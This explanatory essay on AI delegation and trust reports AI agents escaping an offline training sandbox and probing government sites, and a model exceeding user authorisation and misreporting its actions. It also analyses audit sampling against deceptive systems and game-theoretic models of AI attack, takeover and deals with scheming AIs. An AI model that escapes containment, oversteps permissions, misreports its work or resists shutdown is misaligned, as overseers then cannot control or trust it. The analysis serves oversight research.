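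OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training reached the internet when it was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company also stopped other training and testing of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

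That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape and fixed the weaknesses they found. Outsiders had less reason for confidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found further vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

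During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had gone beyond what users authorised and had sometimes misreported what it had done. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The launch claims in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) are mainly about efficiency and the quality of professional work, so they give little indication of how much the new version reduced these problems.

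A company can also pull back without a new breach. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a precaution, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also wrote of "costly delays" to the company's model launches.

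These decisions show that organisations can sometimes withdraw trust from AI systems they have worked with for a long time. They are weaker evidence of how readily organisations do so, because companies choose which pauses to announce, and lawmakers were pressing them to slow down. The losses were also limited. OpenAI lost 11 days of training and nearly two months on a release, and it planned to keep the cancelled model's base for further training, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports. No customer had yet built anything on that model.

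### Reliance that outlasts trust

Withdrawing a system is harder once daily work depends on it. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that after the OpenAI incidents, several American banks limited how long their own agents could work and what they could access, although no bank had suffered a similar incident. The banks kept using agents, and shutting one down can disrupt operations. According to one of Reuters' sources, banks are therefore testing backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection. A bank without a working backup might keep running an agent it no longer trusted.

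People can also lose the skill to take a task back from an AI system if they stop practising it. Suppose a programmer completes 85% of a type of task correctly and hands these tasks to an agent that she believes gets 90% right. A year later, she has lowered her estimate of the agent to 80%, but her own success rate has dropped to 70% through lack of practice. She keeps using the agent because she still expects it to do better than she would, though she would not have started using it if she had thought it got only 80% right.

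The programmer trusts the agent less than she did, but she keeps using it because her alternative has become worse. This is hysteresis in reliance, and trust does not cause it. In the grim-trigger example, by contrast, early cooperation raised each player's confidence in the other. A survey would correctly record the programmer's lower trust, while her employer's usage figures would show no change.

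The best-known evidence that AI assistance can erode skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

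In the second period, the examination date determined whether doctors had AI assistance, so they could not have reserved it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The centres also performed more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first), so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Even with AI assistance, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they might become less attentive sooner than that if they get used to prompts.

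If lost skill did cause the drop, the figures would fit the programmer's situation. The centres would have gained nothing by adopting AI, since detection went from 28.4% without it to 25.3% with it, but turning it off afterwards would have lowered detection further, to 22.4%. Each of these changes is small enough to be due to chance. The detection rates also don't measure how much the doctors trusted the AI. Because the centres kept using it throughout the second period, the study can't show whether a few months without it would have restored the doctors' skill.

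## Deciding how much to delegate to an AI system

A firm that can no longer do a job without an AI system may have to keep using the system after it stops trusting it. Before handing over the work, the firm should therefore decide which tasks to delegate, how many results to keep checking, and how it would take the work back.

### Which tasks to hand over

Delegating one kind of task requires much less trust than delegating everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user should let a system make every possible decision only if its goals and beliefs match hers almost perfectly. If she would prefer option A to option B even after learning everything about how the system thinks, but the system would choose B, she should make that choice herself.

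For a given kind of task, the system only has to do better on average than the alternative. People let financial advisers invest for them despite the fees. If a coding agent saves a firm $5 on each routine task and a failure costs $100, delegating is worthwhile as long as the agent fails less than 5% of the time. If a failure in the payment system costs $10,000 and the saving is the same, the failure rate has to be below 0.05%.

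A system can be worth using even if it does the task worse than a person would. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the example of people who rely on a weaker system so that they can attend to something more important. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable system may face situations its user never would have, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Its performance on existing tasks is weak evidence of how it will perform in those situations.

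### How many results to check

A flawless system might suddenly start failing on 10% of its tasks, with failures that show only when someone checks. A firm that checks a random 5% of tasks would find the first failure after 200 tasks on average and would have missed about 19 others by then. If it checked 20%, it would find the first failure after 50 tasks on average and would have missed about 4.

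A firm that checks a share q of tasks catches each failure with probability q, so it misses an average of 1/q − 1 failures before it catches one. If the failure rate is lower, that average stays the same, but the missed failures are spread over more tasks.

Let each check cost c and each missed failure cost L, and suppose the system works flawlessly for N tasks before the jump. The firm then pays about

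cqN + L(1/q − 1),

which is lowest when q = √(L/(cN)), or when q = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table uses c = 1 and N = 10,000. It leaves out the checks after the jump, which average 10 at any checking rate.

| Cost of a missed failure | Total cost, checking 5% | Total cost, checking 20% | Total cost, checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | **975** | 2,100 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 8,100 | **3,600** | 10,000 |
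| 10,000 | 190,500 | 42,000 | **10,000** |

A good record justifies less checking because it suggests that such jumps are rare. If the firm comes to expect one every 40,000 tasks instead of every 10,000, it should halve its checking rate. But the best rate stays above zero unless the firm is certain that the system will never get worse.

This calculation assumes that one failure is enough to prove a jump. If the system also makes occasional mistakes when it is working normally, the firm may want to wait for three failures before reacting. If the firm checks 5% of tasks, it will need 600 tasks on average to find three failures, and will miss an average of 57 others. The system must also be unable to tell which tasks the firm will check, or the results will show only how it behaves when watched.

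When one failure would be ruinous, checking a sample of an agent's actions afterwards is not enough. Anthropic's figures suggest that few of these actions are irreversible, so a firm that can identify the irreversible ones in advance can review all of them before they take effect and check a sample of the rest afterwards.

### Which results to check

A firm can save effort by focusing its checks on the results most likely to be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses a confidence score for each decision. An auditor reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and a small random share of those above it. The threshold rises when the auditor finds an error above it and falls slightly when the auditor finds one below it.

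Suppose the firm wants about 10% of errors to escape review, and spot-checks 5% of high-confidence decisions. One error found in a spot check then raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below it lowers it. Each error in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors, of which the auditor missed 19. If the auditor catches another 170 below the threshold, 19 out of 190 have escaped, which meets the 10% target. Without spot checks, the threshold could only fall, and the firm could end up like the buyer who stopped checking and never saw another fault.

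The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although good scores save more work. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and data labelling, the share of errors that went undetected was usually close to the target. However, Gibbs and colleagues assume that auditors never make mistakes and that every audit costs the same. Their guarantee is also weak when the system makes few errors. *The Verification Tax* (2026) describes a related problem with checking whether a system's confidence scores are accurate. If errors become ten times rarer, a meaningful test needs about a hundred times as many checks.

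For a long task with many steps, the firm also has to decide how far to let the agent go between checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the cost when a perfect check follows every k steps and the agent redoes any block that contains an error. For n steps, with an error probability of ε per step and a check that costs v times as much as a step, the expected cost is

(n/k)(k + v)(1 − ε)^(−k).

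With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and v = 1, checking after every step brings the total work to the equivalent of 202 steps. Checking every 10 steps brings it to 122, and checking only at the end brings it to 276, because the agent will probably have to redo everything at least once. If the error rate rises to 5%, the best interval between checks shrinks to about 4 steps.

### When a record carries over

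Engineers sometimes justify using a product in a new setting by citing its service history. Schäbe and Braband (2015) call this a proven-in-use argument in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*. But the history describes a particular version doing particular work. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that any claim about reliability should therefore state the version, users and conditions it covers.

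The same agent can have very different records in two teams. If it fails on 1% of routine changes and 20% of database migrations, a team with 2% migrations will see a failure rate of 1.4%, while a team with 30% will see 6.7%. If the second team relied on the first team's record, it would badly underestimate its own failure rate.

One way to discount a record is to count each old result as a fraction of a new one. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) do a deliberately cautious calculation for a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. They find that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the car is unchanged and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

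A firm could use that figure when an AI system moves to a new kind of task. After 1,000 clean checks, the earlier formula gives a 1/1,002 chance, or about 0.1%, that the next task fails. If the old checks count as only 120, the chance is 1/122, or 0.8%. When a missed failure costs as much as 100 checks, skipping a check has an expected cost of 0.82 checks, less than the cost of the check itself, so the firm can still move to spot checks. If a missed failure costs as much as 1,000 checks, the chance of failure is still 0.8%, but the expected cost rises to 8.2 checks, and the firm needs about 880 more clean results before it stops checking everything.

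A fixed discount works less well for a new model version, which may be much worse than the old one. According to *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information from the old system. Suppose the old version failed 1% of the time, and the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has raised the failure rate to 10%. The expected failure rate is then 1.9%, and more experience with the old version will not lower it.

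*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contains an extreme example. A driverless car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality, and assessors are 80% confident that a new version is at least as safe. They may still need another 69 million miles to show with 95% confidence that the new version is 100 times safer than human drivers.

New results are much more useful in the firm's case. If 50 checks in a row find no failures, the chance that the update made the system worse drops from 10% to about 0.1%. Even with one failure among the 50, the chance is only about 1%. The firm should therefore check every task for a while after each update. If the failure rate has risen to 10%, the firm will find the first failure after 10 tasks on average and miss no failures.

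### Many copies of one model

A thousand results from copies of the same model may contain much less information than they seem to. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave copies of a small open model the same questions and found a correlation of about ρ = 0.7 between their errors. The number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth is

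N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

so ten copies were worth about 1.4, and adding more barely helped.

Now suppose the firm has ten copies do each of 100 jobs and checks all 1,000 results. With the same correlation, these results provide only about as much information as 137 independent ones. Copies tend to fail on the same jobs, so the firm wouldn't need this adjustment if they had done 1,000 unrelated jobs.

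An AI system is also a weaker checker when it tends to make the same errors as the system it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers may overstate how independent a group of models is.

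If an agent makes mistakes on 2% of tasks and an independent checker misses a tenth of them, 0.2% of tasks end up with an undetected mistake. If the checker shares half of the agent's mistakes, that figure rises to at least 1%. A firm should measure this overlap on its own tasks, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates depend on which models and questions are chosen and how much agreement one would expect by chance.

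### Raising the stakes in stages

A record that is too short to justify permanent trust may be long enough to justify trust until the next review. If every failure rate was equally likely at first, the chance that the next n tasks will all succeed after r successes in a row is

(r + 1)/(r + n + 1).

After 1,000 successes, the chance is 91% for the next 100 tasks, 50% for the next 1,000 and only 1% for the next 100,000.

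*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. Test flights cannot show that a new type will fly safely for its whole lifetime, but at first regulators need confidence only in six months of flying by a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong, that record helps justify the next six months with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues call a version of this for driverless cars "confidence bootstrapping", according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). The argument for aircraft also relies on evidence from the development process that the software may have no faults. Users of an AI agent that is known to make mistakes can't assume this, so they need to expand its role more slowly.

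The main objection to delegating in stages is that a patient deceiver will pass every low-stakes stage and wait for a larger reward, as in the earlier calculation about a patient betrayer. Stages still limit the damage from incompetence and impatient deceivers, but a longer trial at low stakes does not stop a patient one. The firm also has to limit what the system could gain or destroy at the highest stage, for example by capping payments and requiring approval before irreversible actions.

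Checking should also increase at first when a system is promoted. In the table of checking costs, the best checking rate rises from 5% to 20% when the cost of a missed failure rises from 25 to 400. There is less theory on how to combine these safeguards over time. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses delegation to an AI system that may be completely aligned or completely misaligned, but only for a one-time decision about which patients to treat.

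### Being able to withdraw

Finding a problem quickly does little good if the firm can't act on it. Suppose the coding agent does 100 routine tasks a day, and its failure rate jumps to 10%. Each task still saves $5 but now causes an average loss of $10, so the firm loses $500 a day. If it checks 5% of tasks, it notices the problem after about two days, by which time it has lost $1,000. If its programmers then need 30 days to take the work back, it loses another $15,000.

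Checking 20% of tasks would cut the delay in noticing to half a day and save $750. A backup that takes over within one day would save $14,500, so this firm would gain much more from preparing to withdraw than from checking more often.

The programmers could keep up their skills by doing one task a day by hand, which would cost the firm $5 a day in lost savings, or $1,825 a year. If one task a day is enough to keep the backup ready, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a jump within the year is more than about 13%.

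### Giving up too soon

A firm can also lose money by abandoning a good system after one early failure. Its coding agent is worth using for routine tasks if it fails less than 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 18% in the first 20 tasks and 63% in the first 100. A firm that stops at the first failure will therefore probably lose a system worth keeping, and it will get no more results that could lead it to reconsider.

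Suppose the firm initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent fails 1% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails 10% of the time. The table shows how likely the firm should consider each failure rate after checking the first 20 tasks, which can help it decide how many failures to accept.

| Failures in 20 tasks | Chance that the agent is the worse kind | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
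| 0 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 7.0% |

The firm should keep the agent after one failure and drop it after a second, unless it can continue with a trial in which failures do less harm. Writing this rule down in advance helps, because people react very differently to the same failure. According to the National Academies, when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and how trusting they are in general does not explain the split well.

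### Who should do the checking

Users who check an AI product also protect those who don't. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model this with users who repeatedly decide whether to use an AI product and whether to check it, and developers who decide whether to make it safe. In their main example, the developer earns 4 per round when someone uses the product, safety costs 0.5, and regulators fine unsafe developers 0.1.

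A safe product therefore earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 a round from users who never check, but only 0.39 a round, averaged over ten rounds, from users who check and leave after the first bad result. If everyone tries the product, developers earn more by making it safe when at least 12% of users check.

Each user would rather leave the checking to others. In the simulations, when checking took little effort, developers settled on safe products, and the most common type of user occasionally checked a product they had stopped using and returned if it had improved. When checking took moderate effort, users stopped checking, developers stopped making their products safe, users became vigilant again, and the cycle repeated. When checking took a lot of effort, users eventually abandoned the technology while developers kept making it unsafe.

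If the fine for selling an unsafe product is larger than the cost of making it safe, safe products are more profitable even when users don't check. But the fine is automatic in the model, while a real regulator has to find out which products are unsafe. Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend making checks easier through standard documentation and independent evaluations, as well as penalising unsafe developers.

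Users of the same model face the same faults, which strengthens the case for pooling what they find. Suppose 100 firms use one model on similar tasks and each checks 5% of the results. After the model's failure rate jumps, firms that report failures to each other immediately will miss about 19 failures in total before one of them catches one. If they keep their findings private, each firm will miss about 19 before catching its first, or 1,900 altogether.

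Who bears the losses from a failure also affects how much a firm checks an AI system's work. In *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, Codreanu (2026) argues that relying on AI is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of using it plus the losses that remain with the user. In the American court case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer bore those losses after relying on material a chatbot had invented. Codreanu proposes making the organisations that deploy AI bear more of the losses and keep records of how they verify its work, but nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

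The table of checking costs shows why this could matter. If a missed failure costs 400 but the firm that sets the checking rate bears only 25 of it, the firm will check 5% of tasks, and the total cost to everyone will be 8,100. If the firm bears the full 400, it will check 20%, and the total will fall to 3,600.

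## Promises to AI systems and the precedents they set

A firm that delegates work to an AI system has to decide how far to trust it. People may also want AI systems to trust them, for example so that a system with unintended goals has a reason to reveal those goals. At present such a system has little reason to, because its developer can deceive, retrain or delete it and is not legally required to keep promises to it.

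### Replacing conflict with trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat people and advanced AI as two players. The AI has goals that conflict with people's, plans strategically and is roughly as capable as people are, so neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Each can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. These are the payoffs, with people's first:

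| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The payoffs are Axelrod's multiplied by 1,000, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish a defection in the next round, but here a successful attack leaves no next round.

People could promise the AI basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, while keeping control of its work. Suppose people gain 5,000 by controlling an AI that doesn't resist, and give it 1,500 of that. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and people prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. But if control is worth only 3,999, no division satisfies both sides, because they need at least 4,000 between them. Even when a division satisfies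 both, people would gain by cutting the AI's share later, so the AI has reason to doubt the promise. A contract not to attack would also be unreliable, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack at the start. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which peaceful trade and mutual attack are both equilibria.

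This comparison favours trade too much, because Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker loses everything it earned from earlier trades. If it keeps those earnings, only future trade gives it a reason to hold back. They also ignore discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. With a low enough δ, however, no number of trades is enough, because trading for as long as the game lasts is worth only 3/(1 − δ). That reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. Each side must also believe that the other is likely enough to trade:

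| δ | Average number of trades | Value of trading | Belief needed to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,000 | None is high enough |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 10,000 | 17% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

A δ of 0.9994 is less demanding when trade is more frequent. It allows a 20% chance each year that the relationship will end if the parties trade daily, but less than 1% if they trade monthly.

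The outcome depends on the payoffs. Suppose people and AI systems already depend on each other so heavily that a surprise attack is worth only 2,500 to the attacker. Peace is then an equilibrium even without contracts, because peace is worth 3,000. But if an attack is worth 2,500 to people and still 4,000 to the AI, the AI does best to attack whatever people do, so people do best to attack too. The outcome may also change if the AI faces the company that owns it rather than people as a whole. The company gets most of the benefit from shutting the AI down, but the AI's retaliation could harm everyone, so the company may choose a conflict that people as a whole would avoid.

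### Rights that people can take back

Salib and Goldstein favour granting these rights before AI systems become dangerous. People could make a weak AI work for them, so sharing the gains with it is a costly signal that they intend to cooperate. The main danger Salib and Goldstein see in acting early is that it could create "a point of no return", since rights might be hard to withdraw once AI systems were part of ordinary economic life. They doubt this would happen, because people would probably unite to remove the rights if an AI attempted something catastrophic.

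If people can easily withdraw a right, though, an AI has less reason to count on it. A right can be both revocable and reliable only if people can commit to withdrawing it in response to violence and not merely for profit. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the related fear that AI rights would outlaw shutting down a dangerous system, and argues that the law could balance those rights against safety, as it does when human rights conflict.

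### A narrow promise of honesty

Developers could start with a much smaller step than property rights, which is to give models a way to tell which of their statements are honest. Developers routinely lie to their models in tests because they need to see how a model behaves in situations that haven't arisen, so a model that receives a genuine offer may reasonably suspect another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests how a company could set some of its statements apart.

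The company would choose a pair of markers and promise never to intentionally deceive a model with a statement placed between them. Only designated staff could use the markers, and the company would filter them out of all other text that users or staff typed. It would log each use, have a compliance officer publish a quarterly report, and protect employees who revealed violations. The promise would have two exceptions. Text used in early training could contain false statements between the markers, because public discussion of the policy might include such statements. The company could also test certain models with false marked statements if it had first trained those models not to rely on the markers.

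The draft also restricts some unmarked statements. If a model doesn't know about the policy, the company may not make it a deceptive offer of cooperation, with a similar exception for testing. The draft is deliberately vague about compensation. The company would say it intends to compensate AI systems harmed by helping it, especially those it had deceived, but would not firmly commit to doing so. It would keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it deployed, so that it could still compensate those models later.

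Forethought warns that breaking such a commitment would set a damaging precedent in the area where the company wanted more trust. A promise never to lie is especially fragile because a single deliberate lie between the markers would break it, whereas a claim to be right 95% of the time is consistent with an occasional error. The lie would also damage trust among models trained later, because the policy forbids the company to remove evidence of violations from its training data.

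The risk of breaking a promise is a reason to promise little. If a company has a 95% chance of keeping each of ten independent promises, the chance that it keeps them all is 60%. With three promises, it is 86%. But if the promises are very narrow, employees may treat whatever the policy doesn't forbid as permitted. Forethought suggests committing more firmly to some parts of a policy than to others and saying in advance how each part can change, but its draft, which it calls a rough research note, leaves those details open.

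### Making an offer worth accepting

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers compensating AI systems that may have unintended goals in return for help making later systems safer. It concentrates on systems too weak to have a realistic chance of taking control themselves. It identifies credibility as the main obstacle, citing work on the causes of war by the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell. Both sides may prefer a deal to conflict and still fail to reach one because the AI doubts that people will keep their promises.

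A larger offer can make up for some doubt about whether the AI will be paid. If the AI would need a guaranteed payment of at least 10 to help, and it thinks there is a 50% chance of being paid, it needs an offer of at least 20. At a 10% chance, it needs at least 100. But a very generous offer may be less believable. If the AI thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone would pay 100, that offer is worth 5 to it, while an offer of 20 with a 50% chance of payment is worth 10.

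Redwood Research therefore suggests making the payment independent of the company's goodwill. The company would give money to a foundation whose trustees had a duty to serve the interests of the AI systems it dealt with, within the law and without endangering people. The AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees. If people could verify the AI's help immediately, it should be paid immediately, which would also build a record of kept promises. Otherwise, most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement.

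### When one side no longer needs the other

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, objects to a different bargain, in which people let an AI become vastly more capable than them and it promises them a share of the future in return. Its writers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect such an AI to break the promise. They see human honour as an accident of evolution that training is unlikely to reproduce. They also argue that the AI would have no practical reason to keep its word, since people could no longer punish it.

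People also could not pick out the AI systems that would keep their word. The essay compares people to a used-car buyer who cannot tell a working car from a broken one. If a working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one nothing, she should pay $8,000 only if she thinks there is at least an 80% chance that it works, and the seller's assurances don't help her decide. In theory, two programs that can read each other's code can do better. The institute's researchers designed a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and showed that two such programs cooperate with each other. But people cannot read an AI's mind well enough to predict what it would do after becoming far more capable.

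The theory of repeated games supports the practical half of this argument. In the grim-trigger example, a player keeps cooperating if δ is at least g/(1 + g), provided that a betrayal ends her gains. Suppose instead that people can stop an AI after a betrayal only with probability q, and that otherwise it goes on exploiting them in every round. It then keeps its promise only if

δq ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 1, the AI needs a δ of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating if people are certain to be able to stop it (q = 1), and at least 0.83 if q is 0.6. If q is below 0.5, even a perfectly patient AI betrays them. As in the original example, years of earlier cooperation make no difference.

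Expecting such a shift can also end cooperation before the shift happens. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win, which makes fighting worth 40% of the resources to each. If people would instead win 80% of the time today but only 5% of the time later, fighting today would be worth 64% to them. Later the AI could expect 76% from fighting, so people could not count on more than 24%. An agreement that gave people 70% permanently would be better for both sides than fighting today, but the AI would have no reason to honour the agreement once it became stronger. People who foresee this may attack first. A known final date can undo cooperation similarly, as it did in the laboratory, while an uncertain one has the milder effect of lowering δ.

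Salib and Goldstein reply that trade increases total resources. If they tripled, 24% of them would be worth more than 64% of today's resources, although a stronger AI might concede much less than 24%. They also note that a shutdown system would discourage an attack even if it worked only some of the time. In the formula, it would raise q. They accept that neither trade nor deterrence would restrain an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work.

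Other AI systems might punish broken promises instead. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes giving AI systems legal ownership of their weights, argues that even a superintelligent AI could value a social contract with people as protection against other AI systems. This would help people only if those systems treated a broken promise to people as a threat to themselves. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives a reason to doubt they would, since an AI might deal honestly with partners who can detect dishonesty and cheat those who cannot.

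The objection is much weaker against Redwood Research's deals, in which the AI mostly helps first and people pay later, so the AI has to trust people. The objection still matters for any part of a deal that people cannot check, such as a promise not to seize control later. The essay also does not treat an AI's likely betrayal as an excuse to betray it first. It criticises users who promised ChatGPT $2,000 for better answers without intending to pay.

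### Whether a precedent can bind

A company outlasts its models, but its treatment of one model can affect its dealings with the next only if the next one learns about it. The company chooses the training data, so a clean record may mean that it kept its promises or that it hid the times it didn't. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is honest, and that a dishonest company would have a 50% chance of hiding all its broken promises. A clean record, however long, should then raise the model's estimate that the company is honest to only two thirds. Public reports and whistleblower protections help because they make broken promises harder to hide.

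Redwood Research points out that by default an AI won't remember a negotiation, while people keep whatever it revealed. A written summary or further training could remind the AI of the deal, but the company controls both. A model that expects to be replaced within a year may not value a later payment unless it cares about something that will outlast it. In that case, a foundation could spend the money on that cause. Saving the model's weights would also make it possible to pay the model itself later.

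Companies also withdraw pledges, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was concerned that a developer that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals. It made the change openly, and in November it delayed some training as a precaution, though no pledge required it to. But anyone who had relied on the original pledge had lost the assurance it gave.

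That pledge was a promise to the public, and keeping it could have been extremely expensive. Telling the truth between two markers or storing old weights costs far less, so competition gives a company less reason to abandon those promises. A company could also state that policy changes would never apply to existing deals, although it could revise that rule too. Money that an independent foundation already holds is safer, because the company no longer decides whether to pay it.
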